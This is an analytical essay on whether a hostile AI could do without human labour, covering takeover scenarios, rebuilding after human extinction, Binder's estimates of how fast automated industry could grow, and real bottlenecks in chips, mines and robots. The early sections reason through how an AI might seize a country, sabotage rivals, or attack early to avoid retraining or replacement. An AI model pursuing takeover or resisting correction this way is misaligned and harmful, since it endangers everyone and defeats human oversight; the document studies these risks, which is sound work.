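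*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* outlines a plan an AI could follow if neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman intelligence were possible. The AI takes over one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world. The post suggests that the building stage might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. It also says that the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which would be hard to hide, and that other countries might attack it before it was ready.

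In all of these plans, each year of waiting gives rivals more time to catch up, which lowers q. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI would have to take over every step from mining silicon to final assembly, and that other AIs with other goals would appear in the meantime. Each scenario has to handle these rivals. In *AI 2027* the rivals make a deal, and in the book Sable sabotages most of its competitors and then attacks early because it cannot reach the rest.

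### Reckless and cornered AIs

An AI that needs people might still kill everyone without considering who would repair the power lines. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, since some people kill others and then themselves. It claims only that such an AI would not be on the usual route to lasting power.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI) compared this kind of disaster to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an experimental 2023 agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. It plays the part of an evil AI without considering the consequences, and seizes enough computers, communications and electricity to do terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but nobody is there to answer and the phones do not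 work.

Another commenter there objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence already, and would not make such an obvious mistake. The commenter was not certain, because AI systems so far have combined superhuman skill in narrow areas with very inhuman failures.

The objection has some merit. Killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and an AI that could plan it could probably also consider what would happen to its electricity supply. But an AI might know a great deal about viruses and rather little about how a chip factory runs from day to day. Engineers have never written down much of that practical knowledge, and an AI that had learned mainly from written material would find it hard to tell how much was missing. It might read every manual, conclude that it could run the factory, and discover its mistake only after the people who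 could have helped were dead. The gap in its knowledge that makes an early attack foolish could also lead it to overestimate p.

An AI that correctly understood its position might also attack if it expected to lose everything by waiting. It might learn that its developers planned to retrain it with different goals, or that a stronger rival was a month from completion. An AI that cared only about the long term would then prefer a small chance of rebuilding after an attack to almost no chance of achieving its goals if it waited. In either case, an AI able to kill everyone could do so even if it would itself stop working a few weeks later.

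### Rebuilding from leftover equipment

If everyone died, houses, cars, warehouses and data centres would still contain enormous numbers of chips, motors, batteries and solar panels. An AI with a few remotely operated robots might use these to keep running while it slowly rebuilt industry. If that could work, p would be higher than AI Impacts assumes.

Writers on AI risk have argued over a very small version of this scenario, in which everyone dies at once, leaving one AI with the abilities of John von Neumann on a chip powered by a solar panel, plus two robots it operates remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself on each chip and panel the robots find, and each robot they build from scrap adds another pair of hands. Those who think this would succeed point out that students have built crude remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

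The first dispute was about power. The sceptical side expected the grid to collapse within days and the generators to break within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity long before it could build anything. The other side answered that the solar panel was in the story for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels. The sceptic then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The same sceptic had guessed that an AI that depended on the grid and had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

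The two sides also assumed different things about spare parts. Solar panels are designed to last 25 to 30 years and may work for longer. AI Impacts puts the lifespan of GPUs at only five to seven years, but those who are optimistic about rebuilding say GPUs can last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them clean and runs them well below their rated temperature. The robots might wear out first. A robot built from car parts by another robot will probably be less precise and less reliable than its builder, and the work will also wear down the builder. If each generation is worse than the last, the robots will eventually be unable to build replacements.

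A rough calculation suggests that chip lifespan matters less than how many chips the AI needs. Suppose the robots can reach 100 million usable chips, which fail at random after an average of six years. After 30 years the surviving share is e^(−30/6), or about 0.7 per cent, which leaves roughly 670,000 chips. If each robot needs one chip, that is still a large workforce. But if each needs 10,000, the AI could operate only 10,000 robots at the start and 67 after 30 years. Chips left unused in a cool, dry place would last much longer, so these figures underestimate how many would survive. In the debate, those who thought an AI could rebuild generally expected a human-level AI to need one chip or less, while sceptics expected the first dangerous systems to need far more.

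Scavenging also only postpones the problem of closure, because the AI eventually has to make its own chips. It might use electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a beam of electrons instead of printing the whole pattern with light. The method is very slow, and companies would never compensate by filling square kilometres of warehouses with the machines. But the machines are much easier to build than ASML's, and an AI without competitors or customers could accept the delay. Companies designed the present supply chain to be cheap, so nobody really knows how simple a slower one could be.

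No one has tested any of this, and the scenario favors the AI by assuming that no one survives, which gives it as much time as it needs. If a few thousand people survived in remote places, they could quite easily destroy a single server and two robots. Until the AI had built spares of everything, a fire or a robot's fall could also end the project. It seems likely to me that an AI with two robots would have a poor chance of succeeding, but that a capable AI with thousands of robots and its own solar power would have a real chance.

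### Extinction and loss of control

Even an AI with a fair chance of rebuilding from leftover equipment would usually do better to wait. Scavenging makes an early attack less certain to fail, but an AI that waits can have people build and test a complete new supply chain while they keep the old one running. Leftover equipment therefore matters most to an AI that can no longer wait.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* separates three outcomes. An AI could kill everyone and itself without any robots. It could also become the sole ruling power without robots, by making people work for it. It would need an independent robotic industry only to keep ruling in a world without people. As long as an AI depends on human labour, the third outcome is ruled out, but the other two remain possible.

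Needing people therefore restrains a hostile AI only in fairly narrow circumstances. The AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone before it can replace them when it has long-term goals, understands what keeps it running and has good prospects if it waits. If any of these conditions fails, people have to rely on the AI being unable to kill them all.

Dependence does much less to prevent loss of control. An AI that rules through people has good reason to keep the mines and power stations open, and most of the workers may never learn whom they are working for. Taking control could even give the AI less reason to kill everyone. *Extinction Attacks* gives the usual rationale for doing so, which is that people might shut the AI down or resist its plans. An AI that already controlled the governments and armies would have removed most of that threat, and it would still have its workforce.

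People whose work a hostile AI still needed would keep some bargaining power, and perhaps a chance to regain control, until machines could do their jobs. After that, their survival would depend on the AI's goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them, and a growing robot industry would compete with them for land and energy. How soon this happened would depend largely on how fast robots and factories could multiply.

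## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Machines can help make more machines, so an industry that needed no workers could grow like savings under compound interest. A stock that grows at a continuous rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years, and it doubles every 0.693/g years. At 3 per cent a year, it doubles in about 23 years. At 78.8 per cent a year, it doubles in ten and a half months and is 2.2 times as large after a year. It grows by more than 78.8 per cent over the year because new machines start building others before the year ends.

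*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the second of these rates for an American economy in which robots and computers have replaced every worker but production is otherwise unchanged. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and is a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

Industry does not grow like this today because nobody can manufacture workers. A town whose adults all work in one car factory has little use for a second. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter essay on the same research, estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment.

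### Getting a growth rate from a table of purchases

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. One entry might give the electricity smelters use per dollar of aluminium, and another the aluminium used per dollar of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

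John von Neumann, who also imagined the self-copying machine in a sea of parts, worked out the maximum rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

An invented economy with two industries shows how the growth rate is calculated. The machinery industry needs $50 of machines and $20 of electricity to produce $100 of machines a year. Power stations need $2 of machines for every dollar of electricity they supply in a year, so supplying $20 requires another $40 of machines. Together, $90 of machines produce $100 of new ones each year, and the growth rate is 100/90, or 1.11. If electricity were free, the rate would be 100/50, or 2. Power makes up only a sixth of this economy's output, but it nearly halves the growth rate because it requires so much equipment. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, $9 of the new ones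 would only replace old ones, and the rate would fall from 1.11 to 91/90, or 1.01.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D gives the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it must have in place. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the amount of each product that remains after current use and replacement, and the right side is the amount that must go into new capacity for every industry to grow at the rate g.

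This is an eigenvalue problem, so the equation has solutions only for particular values of g. Only one of those values gives a mix of industries in which every output is positive. An economy with that mix can keep growing at that rate as long as its inputs last, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

### Replacing American workers with machines

Part 1 of the series uses the detailed American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and records of the equipment and buildings those industries own. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power stations, bringing total capital to about $34 trillion. He sets consumption and foreign trade to zero.

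He then adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it can work nearly around the clock. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and provides the computation for about 130 workers. That last figure depends on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

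The results also depend on how many hours a week the factories run. At the "emergency" level, plants operate day and night, as they might in wartime, but stop for maintenance. At 168 hours a week, they never stop. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in years in brackets.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
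| As at present | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full production in existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

The central rate of 0.788 is the emergency figure with $30,000 robots. Binder thinks an economy run by robots would probably do somewhat better, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews.

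An economy growing at this speed would consist largely of heavy industry. Construction would make up about 20 per cent of output instead of 5 per cent, and machinery 17 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Robot manufacturing and data centres together would account for only about 2 per cent, so making labour completely free would raise the emergency rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

By Binder's own figures for emergency operation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate by about two-fifths and lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Those figures don't support his essay's claim that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. An increase of that size is also well within Carlsmith's range. In replies to comments, posted under the name djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could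 be a strong drag on growth, but he expected them to fall before long.

Tables for other rich countries give broadly similar results. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, Binder found that rates with free labour ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54. These tables divide each economy into only 45 industries, which seems to lower the rates a little. The rate for the United States is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with the more detailed table.

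The American data cover 398 industries, but statisticians publish the value of equipment and buildings for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives every industry its group's average. A chip factory, with its extremely expensive tools, therefore counts as an average electronics plant. He doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small share of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs. But he told a commenter that he had not studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

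### What delays do to growth

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and an economy that doubles every year gives up a lot by waiting. Suppose that every piece of new capital starts work L years after the economy has spent the resources on it. The output of L years ago then paid for the capital that starts work today, and the economy was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(gL). If the growth rate without delays is 0.788, the rate with delays satisfies

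g × e^(gL) = 0.788

With a delay of three months, g is about 0.67, so the industry doubles every 12.5 months. With a delay of one year, g is about 0.49, and the industry doubles every 17 months.

The formula is an illustration, not Binder's model, which allows different delays for buildings and equipment. The two still agree well where they overlap. With a three-month delay on everything, Part 1 gives 0.66.

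Delays reduce growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster. Suppose better technology raised the delay-free growth rate tenfold, to 7.88. With a one-year delay, the actual growth rate would rise only from 0.49 to about 1.6. An AI in that position might gain more from building its factories faster than from improving the machines inside them.

The relevant delay is shorter than the full construction time because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations are in place for six months before they become useful, but the last fittings are useful almost immediately, so the average delay is about three months. In his final estimate, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. At emergency operation, costlier mining and energy lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and these delays lower it further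 to 0.59, so the economy doubles every 14 months.

### Reinvesting only part of the output

Those figures assume that all output goes back into growth, but people would want to consume some of it. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods to people. In Part 1 he also tries a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. Under that model, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy would double every 2.2 years.

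Competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing more than twice as much as the second after two years.

An AI that had killed people, or had stopped caring what they wanted, would not need to supply households. The figures for full reinvestment therefore apply better to a hostile AI than to any country.

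### The years of transition

An automated economy could not immediately grow at its maximum rate, because today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how long this shift in production would take.

In one rough calculation, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent, about what the United States spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years because a sector that doubles about once a year grows 128-fold in that time.

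The calculation assumes that a very small automated sector grows as fast as a large one, so it does not show that an AI could start with a tiny industry and soon overtake everyone. A thousandth of a chip factory cannot make chips, and a sector too small to contain every industry it needs would have to keep buying from outside. The NASA team could not say how small a complete set of industries could be for its lunar factory.

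Binder's main model follows 71 industries from their present sizes. An imaginary planner chooses which of them to expand, and must keep consumption at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer. The planner's ultimate goal matters little, because over a long enough period the best way to get more of almost anything is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does better to take the motorway even if it is not the direct route.

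Machinery and metal production double within months in this model. Power is the slowest important industry to expand because it is already large and ties up a lot of equipment, so Binder uses energy output to measure the size of the whole economy. With emergency operation and no construction delays, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 years and reaches eight times its starting level after 4.9 years. If plants keep their present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

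Delays and consumption slow the transition. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Even with a one-year delay and only 30 per cent reinvested, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Raising reinvestment above about 70 per cent hardly helps, because the industries that make machines and metal cannot expand any faster. Under emergency operation, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

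Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, for two reasons. First, people still need most of them, though that would not constrain a hostile AI. Second, much of what a growth economy could spare is housing, which is of little use for building factories no matter who is planning.

These times all start from the day machines can do every job. Binder notes that investors might respond slowly at first, and that the first automated building sites might take longer than later ones. But companies would probably have automated a great deal before that day, which would shorten the transition.

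### Cheaper and older ways of making things

In Parts 1 and 2, robots take over the jobs of 2017 and do them exactly as people did. In Part 3, they can also use other methods, past or present. Offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs exist only because people work in the economy. Removing such things gives a rate of 0.88, even with construction delays, if robots build as fast as the quickest crews have so far.

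Robots could also use less durable equipment. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubles every year, the machine will do nearly all its work after it has become a negligible share of all equipment, so building several flimsy machines now would be better.

Some of the best methods for fast copying may be old ones. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. Binder calculates that this has more than halved the von Neumann growth rate since 1947, assuming free labour. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple machinery can be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

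Together, such changes give him a central estimate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is less certain than the earlier results. It is hard to dispute that robots need no offices, but the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are estimates he got from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and no measurements support them.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

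Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had estimated a similar doubling time in 2025. *The industrial explosion* divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robot-run factories could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology.

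If people working under AI direction had already expanded industry tenfold before Binder's transition began, the robots would start with far more machinery than his model gives them and could reach full speed sooner.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did none of the research. This agreement is some reason to trust the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that an industrial explosion will happen, because all these authors assume full automation and work out what would follow.

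### Tasks, demand and technology

Automation might stall just short of completion. The economists Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of interdependent tasks, in which the weakest tasks limit total output. Very good machines therefore achieve little if people still have to do the rest of the work at the old pace. Jones and Tonetti found that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

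Binder replies that a few tasks AI couldn't do would limit growth less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that AI would have learned the remaining tasks by then. His argument holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. They could probably learn to carry boxes in a few weeks, but not to run a lithography machine.

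Even where the reply succeeds, it is about industrial growth, not whether the AI could do without people. An industrial explosion could be well under way while the AI still needed people for that one task in 20.

Another common doubt is whether anyone would buy all the goods. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is fewer than four doublings, or about four years at one doubling every 14 months. After that, growth would need another motive, such as an arms race between states. An AI with the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro and Bostrom describe could also sustain growth without customers.

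Holding technology fixed makes most of the estimates conservative, because AI systems that far outnumber humans would presumably invent better methods within a few doublings. But Binder does assume one enormous advance, since $30,000 robots that can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing do not exist. In Part 1 he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

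### Possible or likely?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares an interview with Binder, complains that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is true of the calculations, since an eigenvalue can show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not whether anyone will invent the robots or whether governments will allow them.

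Binder also argues that governments would find it hard to refuse the robots. If one American state banned them, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines, and the temptation to build them would never go away. He accepts that regulation would slow the build-out and that companies might take some years to adopt the technology.

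The argument from competition is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about states and companies, not on the input-output tables, and Binder does not assign it a probability. States have sometimes held back when a technology frightened them enough, and an industry made of mines, smelters and power stations would be easier to inspect than most. The tables do suggest that holding back would be a greater disadvantage, because at one doubling a year, a country that started two years late would have a quarter of its rival's production.

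### A whole economy, with its supply chains

The rate of 0.788 is for an entire economy, in which no single factory copies itself. Binder's calculations include nothing that would shorten supply chains. Each robot still contains metal from one place, motors from another and chips from a third, and trucks, trains and ships carry the parts between them. An AI that controlled this economy would have the second degree of independence, freedom from human labour, but would still depend on distant suppliers.

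Long supply chains would leave the AI open to attack. In the invented two-industry economy, an enemy who destroyed half the power stations would also halve the production of machines, even with every machine factory intact. The AI could protect itself with stockpiles and spare capacity, but each spare power station would use resources that could have gone into growth.

Growth at these rates would not give an AI overwhelming industrial strength straight away either. Suppose it controlled an automated industry 1 per cent as large as the rest of the world's, and that this included every kind of plant it needed. It would take between six and seven doublings to match the rest of the world's present industry. That would take nearly eight years at 14 months per doubling, or between two and four and a half years at the speeds in Part 3. The AI's mines, smelters and power stations would be visible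 from the air throughout, and for most of that time the people who might want to destroy them would have far more industry than the AI.

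## What slows factories, mines and robots today

In estimating a doubling time of 14 months, Binder assumed that new buildings start work, on average, six months after builders commit the materials. Few builders in 2026 are that fast, and some of the equipment an automated industry would need takes years to arrive. How much these delays would matter to an AI depends on their causes. Robots that could do wiring would avoid delays from a shortage of electricians, but they would have to wait just as long as people do for concrete to harden.

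### Factories, mines and transformers

Tesla's first factory in Shanghai is the usual example of a fast build. The company broke ground in January 2019, finished the plant in 168 working days, or about eight months, and delivered cars before the end of the year. Most factories take one to two years. But Tesla had advantages that the first factory of its kind would lack. It already made the same car in California, the city sped up the permits, and at first about 70 per cent of the parts came from outside China. The build was fast partly because the plant mainly assembled parts made in other factories.

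Mines take much longer to open. S&P Global, which tracks mining projects, found in 2024 that mines opened since 2020 had taken almost 18 years on average from discovery to first production. Its average for the United States was 29 years. Construction usually takes only a few of those years. Companies spend the rest drilling to find out how much ore there is, raising money and waiting for permits, and a project may be on hold for a decade because the metal's price is low. An AI that mined regardless of cost could skip much of this. It could also start by expanding existing mines.

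A large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between a power station and the grid, can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build each one to order. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time in the United States at 128 weeks in mid-2025, up from about 50 weeks in 2021. Transformers did not become harder to build over that period, so about a year and a half of the wait is time spent in a queue. Demand grew faster than factory capacity, and manufacturers who remembered earlier booms were cautious about expanding. Expansion is also slow because few mills make the special steel and new workers have to learn to wind the coils by hand.

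### Chip plants and the machines inside them

In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey compared chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The gap can be much wider for the most advanced plants. TSMC began building a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and started volume production there in 2020. It began its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024.

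TSMC blamed its delays in Arizona on a shortage of workers who knew how to install its equipment, and flew in technicians from Taiwan. In 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, also complained about American permits and said the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The extra year or so in Arizona therefore came mostly from labour, knowledge and permits. The roughly two years a factory takes in Taiwan, where TSMC has experienced crews and a helpful government, are a better guide to how long the work itself takes.

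The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, each machine costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's plant. The engineer puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. The quarterly figure must be a mistake, because 260 machines a year at that price would bring in more than twice ASML's total sales in 2025. Sixty-five would be about one in eight of the 535 systems of all kinds that ASML sold that year.

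*ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the company plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking for an increase of more than 30 per cent in 2028. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers have asked about orders for 2030. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, less than half as fast as Binder's automated economy. ASML is not expanding as fast as it could, though. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it planned both increases without any new cleanrooms. ASML also sells upgrades that let machines already in use process more wafers.

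The Samsung engineer estimated that chip production would grow 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two or three years if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and also had capable humanoid robots. That would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent. The engineer calls the estimate a guess from experience.

The guess looks too low. Suppose advanced capacity grows by 14 per cent this year and deliveries of lithography machines limit that growth. If deliveries then rise by 30 per cent a year, as ASML plans, capacity will grow by 16 per cent next year and 18 per cent the year after. Growth would then reach the top of the engineer's range without superhuman AI. The engineer says that an increase from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to change the forecast, while ASML's plans would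 raise the number to about 110 in that time.

The better argument in the post is about yield, the share of finished chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Engineers find such defects by running real wafers, and a single run can take months. Companies have usually needed one or two years to raise the yield of the most advanced chips. An AI could analyse each batch far faster than people do, but it would still have to wait for the next batch.

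This delay applies mainly to new processes. Intel has long built its plants as near-identical copies so that a process that works in one will work in the next. An AI trying only to make more chips could likewise copy plants that use a 2024 process, and would have little reason to develop more advanced processes while its industry was still small.

### Would chips hold back everything else?

One commenter on Part 1 of Binder's series thought that doubling advanced chip production every year with current technology might be the main obstacle to doubling the rest of industry. Binder disagreed, answering that planners can make up for long construction times by starting more plants sooner. If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every 14 months, planners must break ground now on enough plants for an economy six times the size of today's.

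The chip bottleneck seems worst at the beginning, because planners can order ahead once growth is under way. For the first three years, the economy would have only the chip plants that companies had already started. The company that makes EUV machines is struggling to supply 30 per cent more of them, so it could not supply six times as many. The commenter was unsure whether any amount of spending could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling if not at the first.

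Another commenter asked whether Binder was distinguishing the most advanced chips from chips in general, since older kinds might be much easier to produce in bulk. This is a serious possibility. Export controls prevent the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying EUV machines, but it makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines. These chips use more electricity for the same work and a smaller share of them work, but an AI with cheap power might accept those drawbacks.

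The outcome also depends on how much computation a robot needs. On Binder's central figures, 100 million robots would do the work of 400 million people and require about three million servers, or 25 million AI chips. Carlsmith's range for the computation needed to match a human brain extends to about a hundred times the central figure. At the top of that range, the same robots would need 2.5 billion chips, and chip production would almost certainly determine how fast the number of robots could grow.

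### Two wartime-style surges

Between 1940 and 1944, the United States raised its annual production of military aircraft from about 6,000 to about 96,000. That is a doubling every year, slightly faster than Binder's doubling time of 14 months. But total industrial output less than doubled over the same period. The country built the aircraft largely by taking workers, metal and machines away from other uses, much as Binder's imaginary planner expands machinery long before electricity.

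Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and converted their plants to make tanks, guns and aircraft engines. The government paid for a new synthetic rubber industry after Japan captured the plantations that had supplied most of the natural rubber. It also paid for Ford's enormous new bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan. Construction there began in spring 1941, but Ford finished only a few dozen bombers in 1942 and did not reach one an hour until 1944. The army kept changing the design, and Ford struggled to find and house workers.

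In the Second World War, American production was limited first by a shortage of machine tools, then by shortages of steel, copper and aluminium. By 1943 the country was running short of workers. Shipyards became much faster with practice. They took about eight months to build the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, but by 1943 they needed only about six weeks on average, because they had learned to weld large sections elsewhere in the yard and lift them into place.

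Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. British regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. Trials took up much of the time in between, because they could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the disease. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had produced roughly 11 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses.

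COVID-19 vaccine makers also converted existing plants where they could. In September 2020, BioNTech agreed to buy a working plant in Marburg, Germany, and keep its trained staff, and it was making vaccine there by the following February. But nobody had sold a messenger RNA vaccine before, so suppliers were making almost none of the fatty molecules that enclose the RNA and had to expand production. Manufacturers also ran short of filters and of the plastic bags that line their tanks. At a plant in Baltimore, a mix-up between two vaccines ruined about 15 million doses.

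In both surges, governments removed two common causes of delay by promising to buy the output and removing many permit requirements. An AI that ruled a country could do the same. Production still took one to three years to reach full speed because it needed equipment, materials, skills and, for the vaccines, time for testing. Both surges also relied on converting parts of a large existing industry. After the first doubling or two, an automated economy would have converted most of what it could and would have to build the rest.

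### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000. The counts may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled machines from its total of about 18,000.

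The rate of growth is clearer than the exact number. IDC's figure is more than five times its figure for the same period of 2025, and the count of 22,000 is almost four times the previous year's. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

Binder notes that Unitree sells its G1 for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The G1 is the size of a child, its battery lasts about two hours, and the basic version has no working fingers. Binder's Part 1 put the cost of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering.

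Most of these robots do not yet do a worker's job. Unitree's early customers were largely universities and laboratories. Chinese manufacturers have put robots on pilot production lines, and at a Beijing conference in August 2026 some robots sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt.

Manufacturers rarely publish how many hours their robots run between repairs. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours. The forearm failed most often. A robot working around the clock, as Binder assumes, would reach 1,250 hours in less than eight weeks.

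### The Cotra and Lee forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast heavily on his experience as a reporter. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed their spread. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion of them that are cheap and easy to repair.

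A simple projection shows why the starting date matters. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, their cumulative output will reach about 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion during 2040. This fits Lee's gap of 10 to 20 years and puts the first 100 million robots near the end of Cotra's ten years. Cotra suggested that she and Lee disagreed mainly about whether existing humanoids count as the start of the trend; if they do not, the count of years has not yet begun.

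#### Hands

Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly need better brains. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to record the touch signals they would need to learn from. She added the usual reply that a robot could make up for poor touch with other senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

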